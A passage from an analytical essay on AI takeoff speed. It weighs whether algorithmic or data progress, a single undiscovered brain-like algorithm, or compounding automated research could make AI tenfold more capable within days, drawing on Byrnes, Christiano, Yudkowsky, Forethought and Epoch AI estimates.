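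The opposite mistake is also common. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". One remedy is to test each idea on models of several sizes and see whether its advantage grows or shrinks. This would identify ideas like the transformer, and perhaps some that start out worse than the existing method and overtake it later, but it would miss any idea that only helps models larger than the largest one tested. For instance, training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time.

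### Better algorithms or better data?

Another objection, made by Beren Millidge in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), is that a large part of "algorithmic progress" comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. Millidge compares two open models with practically identical designs and training methods, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3. Qwen3 performs far better, and Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included huge amounts of artificial text about mathematics, code and other subjects that benchmarks cover. Developers also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers.

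Millidge based this judgement on experience, without detailed evidence, and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, have since run a similar experiment. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ calculations, the newer data were worth a factor of 12 and the newer recipes a factor of 3.7.

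This conflicts with Gundlach's results less than it seems to, because Patel and Han's oldest recipe is GPT-2, which is already a transformer. Their comparison therefore starts after the switch to transformers, the largest algorithmic improvement. Both studies find that later changes to the model were worth less than a factor of ten at small scale. Together they suggest one very large algorithmic discovery, followed by years in which better data contributed more than better designs.

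Patel and Han still think work on models matters. Many changes to model design save little compute in small runs but keep very large runs from breaking down, or make them possible at all. Data quality may also matter more for small models, because they have little capacity to spare for useless text. Combining the newest recipe with the newest data improved efficiency by only 1.57 times a year, a rate at which a tenfold gain takes about five years. Patel and Han attribute much of the gap between this rate and the usual estimates to the small scale of their runs. Epoch AI agrees that data explain a lot of the progress, but notes that some studies try to exclude models trained on other models' output and still find very rapid gains.

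Even if Millidge is right, an AI system could still search for better data, because it can test a filter for web pages on a small model just as it tests a training method. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made this point to Patel and Han, who accept that automated research could speed up data work considerably. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

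The kind of data matters a great deal for whether AI could become far more capable within days. A computer can filter existing text or generate new exercises without delay, but it has to wait for data from a month-long laboratory experiment or for answers that human specialists have yet to write. Filtering is also limited, since most of the collections in Patel and Han's study are selections from the same web archive.

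Some gains from data also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability without raising the highest level. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. This is a gain of more than 30 times only if one leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. It also doesn't show how to build anything better than the larger model.

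### How much room may remain

We can't tell from past gains how many are left. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate that, once AI can do all AI research, training could become another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before it reaches its practical limits.

They begin with a comparison to people. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ calculations, while a human brain performs about 10²⁴ over a lifetime of learning. That is a gap of four orders of magnitude, which they widen to between two and six because both numbers are uncertain. They then ask how far human learning itself is from the limit, and guess at seven possible improvements:

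| Improvement on human learning | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Much more experience for a brain of the same size | 10× | 100,000× |
| No time spent on irrelevant material | 3× | 10× |
| Better teaching material | 3× | 300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3× | 100× |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3× | 10× |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3× | 30× |
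| Direct exchange of information between copies | 3× | 10× |
| All multiplied together | about 10⁴ | about 10¹⁴ |

The first row applies the Chinchilla rule to the brain. Under this rule, a model should be trained on about 20 pieces of text per parameter. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of experience in 30 years, counting one per second. By this standard, people have far too little experience for the size of their brains, although the rule may not apply to brains.

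Davidson and Houlden lower the top figure from 14 orders of magnitude to 10, partly because some rows may count the same gain twice. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a final range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They say the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork and is one of the greatest uncertainties in their work.

The low end isn't a cautious minimum either, because six of the seven rows start at a factor of three. Together these six contribute nearly three orders of magnitude, so if none of the improvements worked, the low end would fall from six orders of magnitude to about three. Past gains don't support the high end. Davidson and Houlden note that the largest gain they know of in Epoch's data is two orders of magnitude in three years, for training a model as good as GPT-2. Even the 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 is only a little over four orders of magnitude.

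However, the dispute hardly matters for a single tenfold gain. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite as sceptics, doubt that a software explosion could last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, but that would still allow a tenfold gain. The dispute matters much more for forecasts of a millionfold gain. Some of the room for improvement may be gone by the time AI research is fully automated, since earlier systems will have found the easier improvements.

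### What a tenfold gain buys

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* tries to translate effective compute into something easier to picture. It starts from AI systems that are already about as good as the best human professionals. Developers can use a tenfold gain in different ways, and one plausible split would give them:

- three times as many copies;
- copies that work 1.25 times as fast;
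- copies that rank 20 times higher among human professionals, such as 50th best instead of 1,000th.

Together, the first two items multiply the amount of work done by 3.75. Redwood guesses that a company at the point of full automation could run 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, which is equivalent to a million researchers. A tenfold gain would then let it run 60,000 copies at about 62 times human speed, equivalent to 3.75 million researchers, and each copy would also be more capable.

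Ranks are hard to interpret once an AI is better than every human, so Redwood also expresses the third item as about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. In a profession of two million people, one standard deviation separates the person ranked about 2,700th from the one ranked 63rd. Redwood bases the 1.2 figure mainly on exams that both people and AI systems have taken. GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Successive versions of OpenAI's early reasoning models improved by similar amounts in competitive programming and mathematics. Other comparisons, such as the progress of the Go program AlphaGo Zero during its training, suggest two to four standard deviations for each factor of ten. Redwood calls the exercise speculative and warns that extra ability beyond the human range may be worth less in some fields.

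On these figures, a tenfold gain is roughly the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Users noticed the improvement immediately, but GPT-4 was not superintelligent. A similar gain within a week would be remarkable more for its speed than its size, unless further jumps followed.

The effect of a discovery also depends on which of the three items it provides. Tadepalli argues that extra copies can't always replace better ones, since no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. A discovery that only made models cheaper to run could therefore increase the number of automated researchers tenfold and still leave them stuck on the same problems.

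Ord thinks unlimited effective compute would solve many problems, but that performance might still level off on those where no program can rate the quality of an answer. Much of the recent progress in AI comes from training on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. Improving algorithms is mostly this kind of task, because a computer can measure whether a model trains faster. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms while its ability to do other economically useful work lags behind.

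## Could one undiscovered algorithm produce the whole jump?

The transformer brought more than a tenfold gain, but Gundlach and colleagues found that much of it emerged only as developers trained larger models. A discovery that made AI ten times better within weeks would have to deliver most of its gain at once, on chips that companies already own. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes this possibility only briefly. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, makes a much more detailed case for it in *Foom and Doom 1* (June 2025).

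### What the brain is supposed to show

Byrnes begins by noting that people can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without anyone stepping in to help, which the AI systems of 2025 could not do. Human brains can do this, so at least one algorithm can. Language models also train on tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of text, which suggests that brains learn far more from the same amount of material.

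Byrnes also thinks the core of the brain's algorithm is fairly simple. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes thinks all of it runs one general learning algorithm that starts out nearly blank. The algorithm's design has to fit into about 25,000 genes, which also have to encode the rest of the body. That design has hardly changed since people lived on the African savannah, yet it let them invent farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution could have prepared them for.

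Byrnes says language models lack this core. They get most of their ability from imitating human writing, and developers make up for what is missing with enormous amounts of compute and engineering. Byrnes predicts that this approach will never lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Byrnes doesn't argue for this prediction in the essay, though the rest of the case depends on it.

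A simple algorithm can still be very hard to find, because there are far too many possible programs, even very short ones, to test them all. The size of the genome limits how long a description of the brain's algorithm can be, but not how long the search for it will take. Byrnes accepts this and guesses that the discovery is "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

Some readers of the essay doubted that such an algorithm is left to find. One cited Beren Millidge, who knows both neuroscience and machine learning and thinks AI models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The same reader noted that several designs quite unlike the transformer perform about as well as it does, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another reader replied that all these designs might share the same limitation. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so neither side can settle this yet.

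### Hardware that is already waiting

Progress in language models depends partly on building larger clusters of chips for larger models. If an algorithm needed far less compute than today's models, its developers could train it, copy it and speed it up on existing hardware as soon as it worked. This spare hardware capacity is the main reason a single discovery could have a sudden effect.

Byrnes guesses that one gaming chip could run a human-level system at human speed, and could probably train one too. *Foom and Doom 1* puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10²². Other estimates of how many calculations a brain performs in a lifetime of learning are higher. The table shows how long training would take on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations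 a second, if they could share the work perfectly.

| Compute to train a human-level system | On 40 chips | On 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²² (Byrnes) | 2 weeks | 8 minutes |
| 3 × 10²³ (a reader of the essay) | 7 months | 2 hours |
| 10²⁴ (Davidson and Houlden) | 2 years | 7 hours |

Even if Byrnes's guess is 50 times too low, a large AI company would have plenty of compute, but a small team would not. The older scenario in which somebody builds a superintelligence in a basement therefore depends much more on the exact figure. The times in the last column are too short, because some steps in learning must happen one after another. Byrnes expects a full training run to take a couple of weeks.

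Memory could be a bigger problem. Another reader pointed out that a brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, which would take up 100 terabytes at one byte each. Each copy of the system would therefore need 1,250 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A cluster of 100,000 chips could run 80 copies, instead of the 100,000 or more that Byrnes's guess implies. Eighty copies would be useful, but they would not transform AI research within days. The objection assumes that software has to store every connection separately, which may be wrong if the brain uses its connections wastefully.

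### From unimpressive to superhuman

Byrnes thinks very little work would separate the first impressive version of the new system from superintelligence. Language models become impressive early because they can copy human answers, but the new system would have to work everything out for itself. By the time it could use language and do useful intellectual work, it would already have overcome most of the obstacles to superintelligence. Byrnes compares the system to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took very little more.

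On this view, 0 to 30 person-years of research might be enough to close the gap. Thirty person-years is a year's work for 30 people, or a month's work for 360. *AI 2027*, a forecast that assumes continued progress in language models, estimates that closing the same gap would take millions of person-years.

Byrnes estimates that the new method would take between zero and two years to go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence. In the zero-year case, a single training run would pass both points, "perhaps within the same week". Deliberately going slowly might add months, but not years.

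Only the low end of this range supports a jump within weeks, and none of it supports one within minutes. If a training run takes two weeks, the system might go from unimpressive to superhuman during a few days of that run, but the run would still end about two weeks after its developers found the algorithm. They would probably need more than one run, since first attempts tend to fail.

The argument doesn't require AI systems to improve themselves, because AI would already be easy to improve (in Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be low). Byrnes accepts that the new systems could also do excellent AI research, but thinks this would only shorten the last part of an already short interval.

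### A map with distant peaks

Someone still has to find the algorithm. niplav's toy model from 2020 shows how an AI might find it abruptly, after a long period with little sign of progress.

The model treats algorithms as places on a map, where the height of a place represents how good that algorithm is at searching. An AI starts at one place and looks for higher ground in two ways. In hill-climbing, it compares its position with the places right next to it and moves if one of them is higher. This soon takes it to the top of the nearest hill, where it gets stuck because every neighbouring place is lower. In brute-force search, it checks every place within a certain distance and moves to the highest, so it can cross a valley if the far side is within range. On a map with *n* dimensions, niplav used these rules:

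intelligence = height of the current place × available resources

search distance = intelligence^(2/*n*)

Resources grow by 0.1 per cent at each step. Suppose the map has one dimension and the AI is on a hill of height 10. The only higher ground is a peak of height 160, 300 places away. The AI can initially search only 100 places in each direction, so it doesn't find the peak. After about 550 steps, growing resources have raised its intelligence to just over 17 and its search distance to 300. It then finds the peak and moves there, which raises its intelligence sixteenfold in one step. It can now search nearly 77,000 places in each direction, so if there were a higher peak beyond, it would probably find it almost immediately.

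niplav generated 14 maps, the largest with 43 million places, and ran the model once on each for 2,048 steps. In nine runs, intelligence jumped at least once after the first step, and in the other five it didn't. One jump in a four-dimensional run was about sixteenfold, as in the example. niplav suspected that larger maps produce larger and later jumps, but the run with the most dimensions had only two early, medium-sized ones.

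None of this is evidence about real algorithms, because the jumps follow from the map's shape and the rule for search distance, both of which niplav chose. The maps came from a method for drawing artificial mountain ranges, which gives neighbouring places similar heights and rarely produces a height of zero. But niplav expects most real programs to have no intelligence and a very few to have a great deal. That fits *AutoML-Zero*, where good programs were rare.

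The model also lets the AI read off the height of any place instantly, so checking 77,000 places takes no longer than checking 100. Real candidates need testing, which may take most of the time. The model also can't be used to estimate how many days a jump would take, because niplav assumed that an AI could design and install an improvement in about a day. niplav noted that large neural networks might need much longer, and rated confidence in the essay as "highly unlikely".

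The model shows that steady growth in search ability can be enough to produce a sudden leap if the landscape has the right shape. Byrnes's argument gives a reason to think it might have that shape. Language models would be the hill that researchers are climbing now, and the brain's algorithm would be a higher peak somewhere else. But the existence of human brains doesn't show how far away that peak is, or whether a path of smaller improvements leads up to it.

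### Would a worse version come first?

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, thinks such a path usually exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that AI will improve very suddenly, disagrees. They debated the question at length online (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

Christiano mainly argues that before any system can do something decisive, earlier systems will be able to do it almost as well. If one system could improve itself explosively in a day, another would have existed "years earlier that could foom in a month", and the explosion would have started with that one. Christiano doesn't rule out very rapid progress, but expects a slower version of it to come first.

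Christiano argues that competition makes it unlikely that one undiscovered algorithm could produce the whole jump. He agrees that a single AI project can suddenly start working when someone adds a missing trick, but the developers of the leading projects have already found the easy tricks. DeepMind's AlphaGo did improve sharply on earlier Go programs, but Christiano attributes this to a large laboratory entering a field of individual programmers, and says that even this jump was equivalent to a few years of progress. By the time AI can take over AI research, he argues, companies will have invested so much that they are unlikely to have overlooked such a valuable algorithm.

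Yudkowsky answers with examples of almost complete versions that achieved almost nothing. Chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's machinery, but nowhere near a tenth of the human impact on the world. The Wright brothers' prototypes before the Flyer were not aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had 95 per cent of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

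A nuclear chain reaction shows how this can happen even when the underlying change is small. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, almost none remain after 10,000 generations, but if each is 1.001 times as large, the number grows about 22,000-fold. A slightly worse reactor comes first, but perhaps only an hour earlier, and it is of little use.

Christiano replies that evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so he expects them to adopt anything that helps with general problem-solving as early as they can, even in a crude form. Yudkowsky thinks this misses the point. He argues that evolution still got from something like a chimpanzee to a human with a fairly small number of genetic changes, so small changes to a mind can sometimes have very large effects.

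Their deeper disagreement is about whether money goes to the right approaches to AI. Yudkowsky borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea of "secrets", which are things that people could know but few do. If how to build powerful AI is such a secret, one group could spend a billion dollars on it before anyone else has spent 100 million, even if the rest of the industry is spending heavily on other kinds of AI.

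AI Impacts, a research project that studied major technological advances, noticed a pattern that partly supports each side. Many of the major advances came after less famous but still notable ones, as Christiano would expect. But these precursors often followed a long period of stagnation, and experts still disagreed widely about which approach would work. AI Impacts did not check rigorously whether the pattern holds in general.

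In a comment on *Foom and Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt restated Christiano's objection that people will have a weaker version of the new kind of AI before they have a complete one, for example because they haven't yet found the most efficient way to do what the brain does. Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if the weaker version had a flaw that still let it do impressive things but kept it from superintelligence until people had spent hundreds of person-years fixing it. He can't think of any such flaw.

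This reply seems too quick, because training language models has involved many obstacles that nobody could have listed in advance. Still, Christiano's argument is much stronger for the crowded part of the field than for the part that worries Byrnes, where a few researchers publish experiments on tiny models and most of the industry ignores their work. A weaker version of the algorithm could exist there for years without attracting the investment that would make progress smooth.

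### Why has nobody found it yet?

If such a valuable algorithm existed, someone might already have discovered it. Byrnes concedes that people seldom overlook a very profitable idea for years, but gives some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. It was still unproved when Byrnes wrote the essay, despite a million-dollar prize, so a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick solution.

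Byrnes also predicts that language models will help researchers look for a new kind of AI only in the way search engines and programming tools do. That prediction looks less likely to hold now that an AI system has solved a Millennium Prize problem, since such a system might also find a learning algorithm that people have missed.

Byrnes's low estimate of the compute required makes the objection harder to answer. One reader suggested that the discovery might come soon because experiments on the scale of a human brain have only recently become affordable, and put the price of 3 × 10²³ calculations at about $200,000. At that rate, 2 × 10²² calculations would cost about $13,000, which many universities and companies could have afforded years ago. So if Byrnes is right about compute, a lack of hardware can't explain why nobody has found the algorithm, and the idea must be very hard to find.

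On the other hand, such a low figure would greatly help an automated search. A cluster of 100,000 chips could do around 2,500 full training runs side by side, each using 2 × 10²² calculations and taking two weeks, which works out to about 170 completed runs a day. The search could test candidates at full size instead of relying on small tests to predict the results of large ones. It would still need a score that rewards partial success. If a nearly correct version of the brain's algorithm learns no better than a wrong one, 170 tests a day would hardly help.

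### New methods start out rough

A new method also tends to start as a hastily written program that uses its chips inefficiently. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a later essay on large language models (LLMs), Byrnes guesses that tuning such a program for its hardware could make it 20 times as efficient. Even after many months of tuning, a further threefold gain might remain.

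Tuning could delay the jump, but it could also contribute to it. AI systems are already good at this kind of tuning, as AlphaEvolve's work on kernels shows, so the first tenfold gain after a discovery might come from tuning alone. That gain would not repeat, because tuning can't raise a chip's utilization above 100%.

It is less clear how much improvement would remain after that. Some people expect researchers to get close to the best possible efficiency quickly. Others expect a long series of small improvements that take thousands of person-years and add up to several orders of magnitude. Byrnes holds the first view and finds some support for it in the history of language models. Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms have improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten since 2018, excluding the transformer and the corrected rule for balancing model size and data.

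As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2. Training it costs $73, about 600 times less than the $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5 and tuning for 2.5.

These are rough guesses, and Byrnes admits to having no experience training language models. The last two factors multiply to 12.5, which is less convenient for Byrnes's argument, because a new method that started out equally unrefined would still have about a tenfold gain ahead of it. A gain of that size took the language-model field seven years. Byrnes expects the new method to improve much faster, because it would need little compute and researchers could test changes quickly. The argument therefore depends again on the estimate of compute.

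### Have language models made the discovery unnecessary?

Language models have improved a great deal since *Foom and Doom 1* came out. In an interview in early 2026, Byrnes admitted that their abilities would probably have surprised anyone with Byrnes's earlier views, and gave up the word "plateau". But continued improvement doesn't show that a system can improve in every direction, since chess programs also keep getting better, but only at chess.

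However, Byrnes did not give up the main claim. A language model stores most of its knowledge in its parameters, which normally stay fixed after training. It has to keep any new idea in its context window, the limited text it can work with at once. People can invent a concept, get used to it over several months and then build further concepts on it. Byrnes doubts that language models could do this for long. He thinks that if they were sealed in a data centre for a hundred years without new material from people, they would not develop new fields of knowledge as a human civilisation did.

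Developers could keep training the models on what the models discover, but Byrnes thinks mistakes would then enter the parameters and lead to further mistakes, unless there were a reliable way to select the good ideas. Mathematics and programming have reliable checks, so this worry applies more to other fields.

Byrnes also cited research finding that models trained to reason rarely solved a problem that the same models could not have solved before that training, given about a thousand attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities easier to use. Byrnes was unsure how far to trust such papers, because researchers outside the leading companies may not know the best methods.

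Progress in language models also raises the standard a new algorithm has to meet. An older estimate for pretraining is that efficiency doubles every eight months. If training efficiency improves at that rate, language models will catch up with a method 100 times as efficient as today's in about four and a half years. At tenfold a year, Epoch AI's more recent best guess for all training, they would catch up in two years. A discovery made 5 to 25 years from now would have to beat the language models of that time. It could still do so if language models have a permanent weakness, but the jump would then consist of new abilities and might not show up as a multiple of effective compute.

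### What would change people's minds?

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find a bet about Codex, OpenAI's 2021 model for writing code, but did not agree on terms. Christiano expected its revenue to reach less than $10 million a year fairly quickly and then double every year. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised if the technology had stagnated for five years, or if it had made a massive leap within two.

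Christiano's view is easier to test because he makes definite predictions about the years before superintelligence. A new kind of AI that spent years as a useful but inferior product before overtaking language models would support his view. A system that went straight from useless to extremely valuable, in an area where companies had already invested heavily, would count against it. He also expects the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky agreed that even one year of 10 per cent economic growth caused by AI would look like Christiano's scenario.

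Steady progress in language models is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's or Byrnes's view, since they expect few signs before the jump. Christiano complained that this makes it hard to credit their view with successful predictions. Byrnes's claims about language models are easier to test. He guesses that someone who spent a year developing an unusual programming language, and kept it off the internet, would still use it better than a leading coding model. A harder test would be to remove a whole field from a model's training data and see whether the model could reinvent that field and keep building on it. Success would suggest that language models don't need the missing algorithm.

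Small experiments could support Byrnes's view if a new method learned from scratch, without human text to imitate, and improved much faster with extra compute than existing methods do. But Yudkowsky warned that the decisive technology might start with no big advantage on the usual tasks and improve rapidly on tasks that few people were measuring. An automated search that scored every candidate on standard language tests could then discard that algorithm.

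## Would each discovery speed up the next?

If no single undiscovered algorithm can produce the whole jump, it would have to come from many ordinary discoveries, each arriving sooner than the last. I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues object that this doesn't follow, because the remaining discoveries may be harder to make. Better AI adds to the research effort, but progress speeds up only if that effort grows faster than the difficulty.

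### An AI that writes papers

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate these two forces with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies. The number of chips never grows, and the copies never get cleverer. Whether progress speeds up depends on how many papers the second doubling takes.

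If each copy of the AI produces one paper a month, a second doubling that takes six papers will take two copies three months. If the third doubling then takes 18 papers, four copies will need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two copies will finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

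| Papers needed, compared with the previous doubling | Papers for the first three doublings | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times as many | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 months |
| 2 times as many | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 months |
| 1.5 times as many | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 months |

Discoveries get harder in every row, so evidence that ideas are getting harder to find can't settle the matter alone. Because the workforce doubles each time, progress speeds up if each discovery is less than twice as hard as the one before, and slows down if it is more than twice as hard. In the bottom row, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so even an infinite number of doublings would take only eight months in total. Infinite progress is impossible, so something must slow the process before then.

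### The growth equation

Most forecasts of this feedback loop use an equation from the economics of innovation. In the notation of Chan and colleagues,

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

where *A* is the quality of the software, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it improves, and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) describes the returns to adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they make less than twice as much, for example because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the proportional growth rate:

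growth rate = *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2^β.

At present, *E* depends mainly on how many people AI companies employ. After full automation, AI systems do the research, so *E* depends on *A*. If doubling the quality of the software doubles the effective number of researchers, then *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Substituting this into the equation gives

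d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

growth rate = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

where *c* is *k*^λ. The growth rate rises with *A* if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that *r* = λ/β is above 1. If *r* is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate. If *r* is below 1, improvement continues but each doubling takes longer than the last. In Eth and Davidson's example λ is 1, and the three rows of the table correspond to an *r* of about 0.6, 1 and 1.7.

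A lot depends on the assumption that *E* grows in proportion to *A*. This is reasonable when algorithms make inference more efficient, because more copies of the AI can then run. More efficient training produces better copies, and Chan and colleagues call it "potentially questionable" to count these as proportionally more researchers. They also think the assumption could be too cautious, since extra copies can't always replace better ones.

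The automated workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens (words and word fragments) a day. In a set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would need no more compute to run than current models. Eth and Davidson describe the possibility that the first such systems would have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of a human expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand experts.

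### What past research suggests about *r*

Nobody can observe *r* under full automation yet, but researchers can estimate it from past research done by people. When software quality and research effort both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every year while the number of researchers doubles every two years, *r* is 2.

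Chan and colleagues rely on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in 2025 for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which suggests acceleration, but the 90 per cent intervals are wide. The interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. The other two, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below 1, so the evidence in those fields is also compatible with progress that slows down.

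Earlier estimates from Epoch AI, which Eth and Davidson collected, vary even more:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |

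Eth and Davidson consider the figure for computer vision the most relevant of these to advanced AI.

Research effort is difficult to measure. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field. A narrow definition of a field leaves out people in other fields who contributed ideas to it, while a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. If the miscounted group has grown at a different rate from the rest, the estimate of *r* can be too high or too low.

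The separate estimate of λ looks odd. It averages 1.40 across the three fields, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that extra researchers bring less than proportional gains, which Davidson and Houlden call the "stepping on toes" effect in Forethought's forecast of how fast an explosion would be. A value of 1.40 becomes implausible for large increases. It implies that a company with 900 times as much research labour would make progress nearly 14,000 times as fast, whereas Davidson and Houlden's median estimate for that increase is 8 times.

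One likely reason for the odd result is that steady growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β. A λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01 fits steady growth exactly as well as 0.70 with 0.505, since both give the same *r*. The difference hardly matters for whether progress accelerates, but how strongly it accelerates depends on λ − β.

### Did the researchers do it, or the chips?

Growing compute is a more serious problem for these estimates. AI companies hired more researchers and bought more chips during the same years, so some gains attributed to the researchers may not have happened without the chips. Chan and colleagues accept that this makes the historical figures for *r* too high for a world where compute stays fixed.

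Cunningham and colleagues show how misleading this could be with a deliberately extreme example. Researchers usually assume that

capability = *A* × *T*

where *T* is training compute, so that a better algorithm always helps. Suppose the true relationship is

capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*

If *T* is 100 and *A* is 50, capability is 5,000. Raising *A* to 100 doubles capability to 10,000, but raising *A* further has no effect until somebody buys more chips. As long as *A* and *T* rise together, nobody would notice the limit. Someone forecasting from that period would expect better algorithms alone to keep raising capability, and would be wrong as soon as compute stopped growing.

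Reality is presumably less extreme, but a milder version could still push *r* below 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach's group that pretraining efficiency rose 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. Measured in doublings, the lower rate is 44 per cent of the higher. If research without additional chips could achieve only the lower rate, even Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate of *r* would fall from 1.9 to about 0.8. This is probably too pessimistic, because leading companies already own enormous clusters, where algorithms suited to large models would work well.

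Other omissions make estimates of *r* too low. Most cover only pretraining and leave out progress in post-training and in scaffolds, the programs that give a model tools and instructions. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single improvements of this kind often helped as much in particular areas as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and occasionally as much as increasing it about 100-fold.

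### How long until a tenfold gain takes a week?

Chan and colleagues use the average estimates to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the difference is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency, so the next two take about 3.4 and 2.6 months.

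For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality has to double log₂(10) ÷ 0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings and add up the time:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

They stop there, but the same equation also shows when a tenfold gain would take a week, a day or a minute. If *A* is 1 at the moment of full automation, solving the equation gives

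time for the next tenfold gain = 11.3 months ÷ *A*^0.39

The later rows of the following table come from this formula. They extend Chan and colleagues' calculation and hold only if nothing else slows the loop.

| Time for the next tenfold gain | Doublings needed first | Total gain by then | Time since full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | none | none | 0 |
| 1 month | 9 | 500× | 17 months |
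| 1 week | 14 | 20,000× | 18.6 months |
| 1 day | 22 | 3 million× | 18.9 months |
| 1 minute | 48 | 4 × 10¹⁴ × | 19.0 months |

So on these assumptions a tenfold gain within a week is possible, but only after AI has improved 20,000-fold over a year and a half, which plenty of people would have noticed. For a tenfold gain within a day, software would first have to improve by six and a half orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden guess that 6 to 16 orders of magnitude may remain, so this exceeds their low estimate. Reaching a tenfold gain within a minute would use up almost all 16.

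The last column shows how abruptly the equation reaches infinity. Like Eth and Davidson's example, it does so at a fixed date, here after 19 months. When a tenfold gain first takes only a week, that date is 12 days away. All faster tenfold gains, including those within a day and within a minute, occur in those 12 days, where the equation is least believable.

Changing the inputs moves these dates by a lot. All three rows below have the same *r*, about 1.39:

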